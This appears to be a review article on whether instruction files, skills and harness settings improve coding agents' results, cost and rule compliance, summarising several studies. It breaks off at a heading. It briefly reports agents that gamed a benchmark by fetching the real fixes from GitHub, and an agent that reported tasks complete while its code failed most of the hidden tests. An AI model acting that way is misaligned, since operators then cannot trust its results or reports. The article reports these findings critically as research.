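# Instructions and Scaffolding for Coding Agents: What Improves Results on Software Tasks

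## What an operator can change, and how results are measured

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit the files of a software project, run commands, and keep working until it judges a task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Each consists of a model and a harness, the program that holds the model's built-in instructions, gives it tools and returns their output to it. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task.

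Besides telling an agent what they want, operators can steer it by writing a project's rules in a file, packaging instructions for common jobs, requiring a certain order of work, or switching to a different harness or model. There is plenty of advice on how to do this, much of it from the companies that sell the agents, but less evidence that the advice works. To interpret that evidence, readers need to know something about what happens during a session and how researchers decide whether an agent has succeeded.

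### A bug fix from request to finished change

On its own, a language model only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex uses that text to carry out tasks. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the operator or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request, and then control returns to the operator.

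Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates one such session and gives the size of every item in tokens, the units in which companies count and bill text. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. In a 45-token request, the operator asks for a fix to a login bug. Just after their login renews, users get a 401 error, which means the server has refused them because they aren't logged in. Before the request arrives, the harness has already loaded about 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for its built-in prompt and 1,800 for the project's instruction file, which holds standing guidance for agents.

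The model then reads the main login file and two files it references, reads the existing tests, and searches the project for a name it has come across. Opening these files loads two short sets of rules that apply only to files of those kinds. The model explains the bug, which is that the code cancels the old login credential too early, and edits the file. A formatting program runs automatically after the edit. The model adds a test that would catch the bug if it came back, runs the project's tests, reads the output, and writes a three-sentence summary. The session now holds a little under 20,000 tokens, and about a quarter of one percent of them are the operator's own words.

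The numbers are illustrative, and real sessions can run to hundreds of tool requests. Bolin points out that the total text sent grows with the square of the session's length, because the harness sends the conversation so far with every step. Providers reduce the repeated computation with a cache, which reuses earlier results as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one.

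Every model also has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises operators to put lasting rules in the instruction file, which the harness rereads after summarizing.

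Nothing in the cycle checks that the work is right. In the login example, the model ran the tests because it chose to. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude stops "when the work looks done", and without a test or another check it can run, the operator has to find the mistakes.

### The operator's options

The things an operator can change differ mostly in when they reach the model and whether they depend on its attention.

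| What the operator changes | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|
| The request | Once, when the operator sends it; it stays until the harness summarises the conversation |
| The instruction file | At the start of every session, whether or not it bears on the task |
| A skill (a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts) | Name and description at the start; the rest only when the agent or the operator opens it |
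| The procedure (plan first, test first and so on) | As words in the request, the instruction file or a skill, or as a mode of the harness, such as one that forbids edits during planning |
| An automatic check | The harness runs it at a fixed moment and may pass the result to the model |
| The harness | Its built-in prompt and tool descriptions go along with every step |
| The model | The model is what reads all of the above |

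An operator who wants a formatting program to run after every edit can ask for it in a request, which covers one task, or in the instruction file, which covers every session. The model will usually follow the instruction file, but Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that a model can fail to follow a written rule in a long session or an ambiguous situation. The operator can instead use a hook, a script that the harness runs whenever a certain event occurs. The model doesn't need to remember the hook or even know that it exists. OpenAI's *Customization* similarly advises Codex users to back up the instruction file with programs that enforce its rules.

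A hook guarantees that a check runs, but not that the agent's work passes it. An operator can set Claude Code to run a project's tests whenever the agent tries to stop, and to block it from stopping while they fail. After eight blocks in a row, though, Claude Code lets the agent stop anyway.

Every line of an instruction file takes up room in the agent's context in every session, even when it is irrelevant. A skill takes up very little until it is opened. In Anthropic's simulated session, the descriptions of all available skills total 450 tokens, while the full text of one skill for saving and publishing changes is 620. The risk with skills is that the agent won't open one when it would help. OpenAI says only that a clear description makes agents open skills more reliably.

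All this comes from the companies' own documentation. It is good evidence of when a file loads, since they built the programs that load it, but much weaker evidence that loading it helps.

### A sample instruction file

Claude Code looks for an instruction file with the name CLAUDE.md, and Codex and many other agents look for one with the name AGENTS.md. According to the format's own site, AGENTS.md, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it and it has no required contents. A very short file for the login project might look like this:

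```
Instructions for coding agents

Commands
- Run the tests with `npm test` before you finish.
Conventions
- Check the input of every API request with the Zod library.
Folders
- `src/api` holds the server code and `src/lib` holds shared helpers.
General
- Write clean code.
```

The four lines of guidance are all of different kinds. The first is a command that the agent will run as written, so it needs to be correct. If someone renames the test script and forgets to update the file, the agent will follow an outdated instruction.

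The second is a project convention, a choice the team could have made differently. Even a model that knows a lot about programming can't know which library this team picked unless it happens to open a file that uses it.

The third line describes the folders, and advice on this conflicts. The AGENTS.md site lists a project overview among the popular things to include. In its help pages, Anthropic recommends keeping a three-sentence account of how the main pieces fit together and leaving out anything obvious from the file tree, which the agent can list in one step. Developers seem to like such descriptions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) looked at the instruction files of 12 open-source projects. Eight had an overview of the code, and four of those went through the folders one by one.

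A general instruction like "Write clean code" takes three or four tokens, but nobody could tell from the finished change whether the agent had followed it. Instructions to run a command or follow a convention are easier to check. The session log shows whether `npm test` ran, and a simple search shows whether new code uses Zod.

### How studies score an agent

Most experiments on coding agents take their tasks from bugs reported and fixed in real projects. Researchers restore the code to its state before the fix and give the agent the bug report. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 such tasks, two sets of tests determine the result, as Epoch AI describes. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. The other already passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which catches agents that fix one thing and break another. The agent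 never sees either set.

Well-known projects seldom had instruction files when the benchmark's bugs came up, so Gloaguen and colleagues built their own collection, narrowing 5,694 proposed changes from 12 less famous Python projects to 138 tasks. Many of the original descriptions were too thin to work from, and most of the changes came without usable tests, so an AI agent wrote fuller descriptions and new tests. The researchers kept tests that failed on the old code and passed on the real fix, and checked the results by hand. This makes the tasks fairer, but also tidier than the original requests, some of which had no description.

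The main score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass every hidden test. Researchers give differences in percentage points, so if an agent passes 50 tasks in 100 without an instruction file and 54 with one, the gain is 4 points. They also count steps and measure cost. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compute cost by sorting each run's tokens into fresh input, input from the cache and output, and multiplying each by the provider's list price. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) report that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run through one harness and $1.86 through another, and that most of the gap came from how much of the input the cache supplied.

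An agent can also pass a task by looking up the fix instead of working it out. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, agents from two model families fetched the real fix from GitHub, where the projects keep their code, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the agents' network access. Gloaguen and colleagues left web access on, checked the records by hand and found no such copying.

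The tests themselves are often faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some hidden tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others are so loose that they accept incomplete fixes. Broken tasks distort results less when a study compares the same agent with and without some piece of guidance, because both runs use the same tasks, but they still make the effect harder to measure. If no agent can pass 30 of 100 tasks, a 10-point gain on the other 70 becomes a 7-point gain overall.

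Guidance also can't improve results much when a model already passes nearly all the tasks. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks outside the hardest group, depending on the harness.

A project may reject a change even if it passes the tests fairly. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The reviewers also rejected about a third of the human fixes that the projects had actually adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no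 chance to respond to comments, so newer agents that can respond to a reviewer may well do better.

Some of the rejected changes didn't work, some broke code elsewhere, and some ignored the project's standards. The last group matters most for guidance, because a line stating a project convention could make a change much more welcome to maintainers without changing the pass rate.

### Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

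An agent run twice on the same task, with nothing changed, may pass once and fail once. Models choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token and produce the same output every time. In practice it doesn't, because of small rounding differences and the way servers process many requests together. Since the model's output is added to its prompt, a tiny early difference can lead to two quite different runs.

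Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs by running each of twelve setups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. One agent solved 63.5% of the tasks in a single try, on average. Given five tries, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so roughly a quarter of the tasks would have a mix of passes and failures.

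Results are similar on harder tasks. Liu and Han took the 45 hardest tasks in the same collection and found that rerunning them with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of them at the median. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages differed from one another. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

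An experiment that tries each task once, like that of Gloaguen and colleagues, can still be informative because luck partly averages out over hundreds of tasks. But a gain of two or three points from a single pass through a benchmark could easily be luck, and so could an improvement that an operator noticed yesterday after adding a new instruction file.

### Three kinds of evidence

Of the three kinds of evidence, only controlled experiments can show that guidance caused a difference in results, because they give an agent the same tasks with and without the guidance and hold everything else fixed. Their findings apply to the models and tasks tested, usually short self-contained fixes, and to whatever the hidden tests measure. Records of real use, such as the instruction files and past changes of thousands of public projects, show what people do with agents and what tends to accompany good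 results. They can't easily show why, since a team that keeps a careful instruction file probably keeps careful tests too, and the tests may be the cause. Practitioners' reports come from people who have built real software with agents over weeks or months, and they cover situations that benchmarks rarely include, such as a project that grows too large for any one session. These reports seldom include a comparison without the guidance, successes are more likely to be written up than failures, and some of the writers sell the tools they describe.

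## Experiments that add or remove a whole instruction file

Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whole instruction files by running agents on 438 tasks. They built 138 of the tasks, which they call CTXBench, from lesser-known projects. The other 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a selection of bugs from 11 popular Python projects.

### Pass rates and cost across four agents

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no instruction file, because they had deleted any that the project contained. In the second, it had a file that a model had written beforehand, using the command that the agent's maker recommends for this. In the third, it had the file that the project's own developers had written, as it stood just before the real fix. They ran the third condition only on CTXBench, because the SWE-bench Lite projects had no developer-written files.

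Four agents tried every task once under each condition. The table shows their pass rates on CTXBench, with the average cost of a task.

| Agent and model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
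| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Averaged over the four agents, the pass rate was 59.6% with no file, 57.8% with a machine-written one and 62.0% with the developers' own. On SWE-bench Lite it was 48.8% with no file and 48.3% with a machine-written one. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference, so chance could easily explain these gaps. Claude Code's pass rate fell 8 points with a machine-written file, but that is a difference of 11 tasks out of 138, each attempted once, and identical runs can differ by several points.

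Gloaguen and colleagues have softened their description of this result, though the averages hardly changed. Their February 2026 abstract said that instruction files "tend to reduce task success rates". They changed this to "no improvement" for the ICLR conference, and their latest version calls both the gain from developers' files and the loss from machine-written ones marginal and not statistically significant. Press coverage followed the first version. For example, InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported a 4% gain and a 3% loss. These are percentages of the starting pass rate, equal to about 2.4 and 1.8 percentage points.

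The evidence that these files raise costs is much stronger. Machine-written files made the average task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on CTXBench, and the developers' files added about 19%. If the files made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large (the p-value) would be below 0.00001 for machine-written files on SWE-bench Lite, 0.0006 for them on CTXBench, and 0.013 for the developers' files. Agents also took between two and four extra steps per task. Codex with GPT-5.2 had by far the largest cost increase, 42% with the developers' files and 50% with machine-written ones.

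### Where the extra cost came from

Pass rates stayed flat, but agents don't seem to have ignored the instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used tools far more often when the files mentioned them. Agents used uv, a program that installs the outside code a Python project needs, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than once per hundred tasks when it didn't. Use of tools specific to one project rose from fewer than 0.05 times per task to 2.5.

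Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more, read and wrote more files, and reasoned for longer. With the developers' files, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens before it acted, and GPT-5.1 mini used 2% more. The researchers suspect that the extra instructions make a task harder.

The best evidence that costs rise because agents follow the files' instructions comes from a follow-up experiment that removed one section at a time from the machine-written files and reran Codex with GPT-5.2. Removing the section on testing cut the cost of a CTXBench task from $0.47 to $0.37 and that of a SWE-bench task from $0.33 to $0.28, both statistically significant drops. The pass rate fell by 1.5 points on one benchmark and rose by 3.4 on the other, but neither change was significant. So the agent ran more tests because the file told it to, which raised the cost but left the pass rate about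 the same.

Neither kind of instruction file meaningfully reduced the number of steps agents took before first touching a file that the real fix had changed. Three of the four models put a project overview in at least 95% of the instruction files they wrote, and an overview ought to save money by shortening this search. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already loaded it.

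Deleting only the overview from the machine-written files lowered GPT-5.2's pass rate on CTXBench from 68.1% to 62.3%, the largest drop from any deletion. The difference is eight tasks (p = 0.15), so it may well be due to chance. The same deletion changed almost nothing on the popular SWE-bench projects. An overview could plausibly matter more in a project the model has never seen, but this experiment is too small to settle that.

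### Machine-written and developer-written files

On CTXBench, agents scored about 4 points higher on average with the developers' files than with the machine-written ones. Three agents did better with the developers' files, and the fourth did equally well with both. The developers' files also tend to be shorter. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the machine-written files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation, while developers add information that isn't written down anywhere else.

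To test this, they generated the machine-written files as before, then deleted the project's documentation and example code before the agents started work. They left out Claude Code because of the expense. The other three agents did 2.7% better on average with a machine-written file than with none, and also did better with it than with the developers' file. A file that an agent generates by reading the project therefore helps somewhat when the project is badly documented, but very little when the agent could have read the same material itself.

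Using a stronger model to write the file made no consistent difference. Files by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 raised the pass rates of the two weaker models by about 2% on SWE-bench but lowered them by about 3% on CTXBench. The length of the file and the choice between Codex's and Claude Code's prompts for generating it also made little difference.

One developer, whose comment InfoQ reprinted, drew the opposite conclusion from the study. The developer argued that an instruction file is most useful when it contains knowledge that the model lacks and can't infer, which teams collect slowly by watching agents get stuck. Companies' private code depends on a lot of such knowledge, while the young public projects that already had instruction files have little of it. The experiment with the deleted documentation lends this some support, because the file held information that the agent couldn't get elsewhere.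 But that is far from a test on private code, and Gloaguen and colleagues used only public projects.

### Shorter runs in one experiment, no change in another

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured time and tokens rather than pass rates. Of 132 public projects with instruction files, 89 had a single AGENTS.md in the top folder, and 26 of those files described the project, its structure and its conventions. The researchers picked ten of these 26 projects at random and took 124 small changes that the projects had accepted, each with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. A model wrote a task description from each change, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex attempted every task with and without the file.

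With the file, the median run time fell by 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the model's median output fell by 17%, from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. Both differences are statistically significant. Input, which makes up nearly all of the tokens in a run, did not change significantly. Its median rose by 3% and its mean fell by 10%.

The researchers did not run tests on the resulting code. They read the agent's changes for 50 of the tasks and confirmed that it had made a real attempt each time. This check would catch runs that were quick because the agent gave up, but not runs that were quick because it missed something.

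Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, measured both correctness and effort, on far fewer tasks. The tasks come from three Python projects: the package manager pdm, Google's Firebase toolkit for servers, and the compiler opshin. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no guidance, three times with the project's full AGENTS.md, and three times with a set of topic pages it could open as needed, for a total of 288 scored runs.

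Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no guidance and 55.6% with either the file or the topic pages. Codex passed 58.8% with no guidance, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the topic pages. None of these differences is statistically significant, and with so few tasks the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. On most tasks, the agents passed every run or failed every run regardless of guidance. On the four tasks where Codex's results varied, it passed seven of 12 runs with no guidance and five of 12 with each kind of guidance.

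Khatri did find one change in how an agent worked. The opshin file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with it, and 1.7 times with the topic page, which for this project held the same text. Its runs were also about 24% shorter. These results come from four or five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the fact. Codex's runs did not get shorter. On the Firebase project, whose tests are fast, Claude Code's runs got slightly longer with guidance.

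### Why the experiments disagree about cost

With the developers' own file in place, the studies reported these changes in effort:

| Agent and model | Study | Change with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Gloaguen and colleagues | Cost per task up 42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Lulla and colleagues | Median time down 29%, median output tokens down 17% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Khatri | Time and output tokens within 4%, same number of tool calls |
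| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Gloaguen and colleagues | Cost per task up 13% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Khatri | No significant change overall, time down 24% on opshin |

Some of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. In Lulla and colleagues' average run, output was less than 2% of the input. An agent can finish sooner and write less but still cost about the same to run, because the bill includes rereading the conversation at every step.

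That can't be the whole explanation. Mean input and output tokens both fell with the file in their data, so a bill calculated from those averages would have been lower. Gloaguen and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.2 used more reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. The two studies tested closely related models in the same harness, but token use moved in opposite directions.

The second of the two earlier teams ran two of its four agents in Codex and saw its steepest rise in cost there, so Khatri is wrong to suggest that the teams disagree because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude models. Khatri also suggests that the differences come from the mechanics of putting a file into the prompt. A longer prompt adds tokens, but it's hard to see how it would make a run shorter or get the model to write less. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no clear relation between a file's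 length and a task's cost.

Task size is a more plausible explanation. Lulla and colleagues deliberately chose small changes, while the real changes behind CTXBench average 119 lines and reach almost 2,000. From the numbers, I think the content of the files is the most likely explanation.

An instruction file's effect on cost may depend on whether its lines add work, such as by asking for more tests, or reduce it, such as by warning against a slow test suite. Deleting the testing section made GPT-5.2 cheaper to run, and the warning in the opshin file was associated with shorter runs for Claude Code. Nobody has compared the three sets of files line by line, so this is a guess, but looking for lines that ask for extra work may help operators predict a file's effect on cost.

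### Missing skill or missing knowledge

Khatri also proposes that instruction files don't raise pass rates because they can only supply facts, while agents fail because they lack skill. The evidence is four tasks in which an agent came within one to four hidden tests of passing. On one opshin task, the agent implemented an entire optimization but introduced a bug. On a Firebase task, it had to renew login tokens before they expired, but wrote code that retried after a refusal.

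Khatri judged that no line in an instruction file would have closed these gaps. Khatri also reran two of the tasks under all three conditions, for 36 runs in total. Guidance never turned a failing task into a passing one. On the Firebase task, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no guidance, one with the file, and none with the topic pages.

Khatri's choice of failures weakens this argument. An agent that fails only a few tests has usually found the right part of the code, so a sample of near misses leaves out the agents that never found it. The Firebase failure is also a doubtful example of missing skill. An agent that knew the maintainers wanted early renewal could probably have written it, although that detail belongs in the request more than in a standing file.

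Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, studied an agent that often got lost. It used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, limited to about 16,000 tokens of context. For each project, they first produced a short summary of the main files and how they connect, plus some general advice. The model then invented ten practice bugs, tried to fix them, graded its own attempts and edited the guidance to address what went wrong. It repeated this for three to five rounds.

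Over four runs of SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate was 25.5% with no guidance, 28.3% with the first summary and 33.0% with the refined version. The order was the same in all four runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the agent more often producing a change that the benchmark could test, which it did on 56% of tasks with the refined version and 42% with no guidance. In every condition, about 59% of the testable changes passed.

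Shepard and Albrecht then read the 31 tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the refined guidance. In most of them, the bug report names a feature that users see, while the fix belongs in an internal file with a different name. For example, fixing a bug reported in IsolationForest, a tool in the scikit-learn library, required changing a more general class, BaseBagging. This kind of project knowledge helped the agent.

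However, it helped a weak model that could see only a little of the project at once. The stronger agents in the ETH Zurich experiment found the right files about as quickly without an overview. Almost half of the lines that the refinement added were also about procedure, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, so project knowledge may not account for the whole gain. The method also doesn't transfer easily between models, since guidance tuned on one small model made another model's runs less stable.

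*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Files of rules raised the pass rate by 13.8 points on a subset of SWE-bench Verified tasks chosen to separate good setups from bad ones, so the gain over the whole benchmark would presumably be smaller. Random rules helped exactly as much as rules that experts had selected. The gain is hard to reconcile with Khatri's finding of no effect, but the result for random rules is consistent with the claim that project knowledge isn't what makes the difference.

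Khatri's explanation is therefore best supported for strong models working on well-documented Python projects. With a weaker model, or a project that has no documentation, telling the agent where things are seems to help.

### Newer models and a less familiar language

Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the ones in these experiments. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun on models from late 2026. In October, Dhuri gave four agents three-step tasks in small web applications built for the study. Claude Code ran Opus 5.5, Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI ran mainly Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenCode ran a DeepSeek model. The agents worked with no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules, or a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules. Dhuri scored the average share of hidden tests the finished code passed. This measure is more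 lenient than the pass rate, because a program that fails one test in eight still earns most of the credit.

With no file, all four agents scored between 96% and 99%, so a file could barely improve their scores. With the rules file, three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although it scored 100% with the neutral file.

The cause was a rule that programs must require a unique key with any request a caller might send twice, so that they never carry out the same request twice. The file gave payments as an example, and Codex also applied the rule to other kinds of request. The hidden tests failed because they never sent a key. The other three agents followed a different line in the file, which told them to do exactly what the task asked.

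Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests and ran each combination once, so the size of the drop applies only to this file. The drop was also hard to notice, which should worry an operator. Codex's own tests passed every time, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the work complete although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

With Claude Code, the file added three cents to a job that cost about 78 cents, and the neutral file added about the same. This increase was smaller than Sonnet 4.5's on CTXBench, but the programs were also much smaller.

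Dhuri's applications are in Python, like the tasks in every pass-rate experiment above. Models have seen a lot of Python in training, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this may hide a benefit that would appear in rarer languages. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (August 2026) gives some evidence for this. In its experiment, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna wrote proofs in K, a specialist framework for defining programming languages and proving facts about programs. The checker accepted 72.6% of its 372 attempts without a kit of guidance and 83.9% with it, and the agent needed about half as many turns with the kit.

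With the ordinary language definitions, the kit raised the number of accepted proofs only from 107 to 111, out of 124. With each of two altered versions of the definitions, "renamed" and "swapped", it added 19. This is consistent with guidance helping most where the model can rely least on memory. The kit is not a project's instruction file, so these results are only loosely comparable with those of the Python experiments.

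### What the hidden tests leave out

Instruction files may have little to add to these tasks because the descriptions are already detailed. When Gloaguen and colleagues had SWE-bench descriptions rewritten to be as detailed as CTXBench's, GPT-5.2's pass rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. An agent that already has a precise description of the expected behaviour needs less background. Operators' everyday requests are often much vaguer than these descriptions.

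Hidden tests also can't show whether an agent followed a project's conventions, which is a large part of why teams write these files. The researchers removed checks that were too specific from 25 of the 138 CTXBench tasks. For example, one opshin test had required the exact wording of an error message. Removing that check is fair to an agent that solved the problem in its own words, but an agent that matched the project's wording then gets no credit for it.

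Similarly, agents that had read about uv in the file used it, as the team wanted, but an agent that installed its packages some other way could score just as well. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri asked maintainers whether they would rather accept the change made with the file or the one made without it.

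## Experiments on single rules: whether agents follow them, and what happens when a rule is wrong

Hidden tests mostly don't measure whether an agent followed its instruction file, so several teams have measured this directly. They give an agent a checkable rule and count how often the finished work complies. Other teams have given agents outdated or unsuitable rules to find out what harm following them does.

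### The length of the file and the place of the rule

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that no agent would follow by accident. Every function that Claude Code wrote or changed had to start with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the rule, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so every marked function in the other sessions was a response to the configuration file.

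McMillan ran 1,650 sessions across two web projects, changing four features of the file one at a time. The table shows the share of functions that the agent marked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model on the smaller project.

| What McMillan varied | Share of functions marked |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
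| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The contradictory rule banned ordinary comments inside functions, yet the agent still marked just as many functions. For file length and contradiction, McMillan found positive evidence of no effect within the ranges tested. For the rule's position and the number of files, the experiment can only rule out effects larger than about six points.

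The task made much more difference than the file. The agent marked 84% of functions when it created a single button, 45% when it rearranged an existing sidebar, and 71% when it built a new analytics page, which needed about as many functions as the sidebar. Only the sidebar task, one of five, mainly involved changing existing code, so these results can't establish whether agents follow rules less well when editing code than when writing it.

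The agent also followed the rule less often as it wrote more code. With each additional function in a session, the odds that it would add the comment fell by 5.6% on average. An agent that starts with a 70% chance of adding the comment would have about a 57% chance ten functions later. The decline was uneven. In two thirds of the sessions, the agent left the comment off at least one function, typically starting with the fourth, but it still added the comment to 55% of the functions after the first miss. The odds fell by 17% with each function on the analytics page, while a task that added a login system showed no clear overall decline.

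McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the results, and wants it independently replicated before anyone relies on it. The decline also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and on the second, larger project. The overall rates were less stable. Given the same file, Opus 4.6 marked 55% of functions where Sonnet 4.6 marked 68%, and Sonnet marked 57% on the larger project. An operator who checks only the first few functions of a long change could easily miss that the agent later stops following a rule.

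### The wording of the rule

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of the rule, which McMillan had kept fixed. They took 86 tasks from CTXBench, Gloaguen and colleagues' collection, and added a similar marker rule as the last line of each project's real instruction file. One version was a direct instruction to add the comment, and another was the same instruction with a reason. A third began "If you add or modify a Python function", and a fourth began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

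Each agent tried each task three times with each version. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent wrote or changed had the comment, which is stricter than McMillan's count.

| Agent and model | Direct | Direct, with a reason | "If you..." | "Never... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
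| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The first three agents followed the "if" version less often than either direct version. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition gives the agent something to judge before it acts, which makes the rule easier to overlook. Giving a reason for the rule made no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance rate by 22 points, and tripled gpt-oss-120b's low rate. The two open models on Qwen Code rarely followed the rule, however it was phrased. They ran on no other harness, so the cause could be the models, the harness, or both.

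For Sonnet 5, the gap between the best and worst wording was 54 points. The largest gap in McMillan's table is under eight. The two experiments used different models and counted differently, but they suggest that an operator should spend more effort on wording a rule than on deciding where to put it. However, Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one sentence in each style. Their ban, "Never... without", is a double negative, so an ordinary ban might do better.

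### Rules that go against an agent's habits

Few real projects require a marker comment in every function. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tests a much wider range of rules, drawn from a survey of public projects' instruction files and similar documents. Each of its 60 coding tasks has several requests in a row and 25 to 35 rules in force. Twelve models tried every task three times, and the researchers scored 256 different rules individually. Each rule appeared in a plausible place: the system prompt (where a developer sets the agent's role, separately from the harness's own fixed instructions), a tool or skill description, the project's instruction file, or the operator's request.

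An agent that complies with a rule may only be doing what it would have done anyway. To check for this, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with rules removed and recorded what the models did by default. Where they lacked such evidence, they used labels assigned by other means. The models complied with 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that went against their defaults. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points.

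Agents followed preferences, such as a request for a compact report, most often, at 90.6%. Huang and colleagues think this is because preferences often match what models do already. The rate was 79.7% for conditional rules, 79.4% for numerical limits, and 76.0% for plain commands and bans. By topic, agents did worst on rules about controlling output, at 70.9%. In about 77% of all failures, the agent left out something a rule required. That share is high mostly because the benchmark has far more rules that require something than rules that forbid something. Agents broke the two types at similar rates, 23.8% and 20.8%.

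Conditional rules did slightly better than commands in Harness-IF, which seems to conflict with the results of Tsuchida and colleagues. But the conditional rules and the commands in Harness-IF are about different things. Tsuchida and colleagues worded the same rule in different ways, so their result is the better guide to wording.

The percentages are unreliable. A language model, GPT-5.2, had a part in nearly 87% of the verdicts. In an earlier check, its verdicts matched the human ones 69% of the time, and when the researchers swapped in a different judge, the two judges agreed on only 62% of verdicts. The finding about defaults seems more reliable, because all 12 models still did worse on rules that went against their defaults in the part of the data that ordinary programs scored without a language model. The average gap there was larger, at 13 points.

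In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models two contradictory rules in two different places, swapping the rules so that each place held each rule equally often. The system prompt, the instruction file and the operator's request tied for highest priority, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. Operators therefore can't assume that models will follow a request that contradicts the instruction file, even though the request is more recent and more specific. The experiment had 916 runs but only four pairs of rules, and three of the nine models showed a somewhat different order.

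### Instructions in real projects

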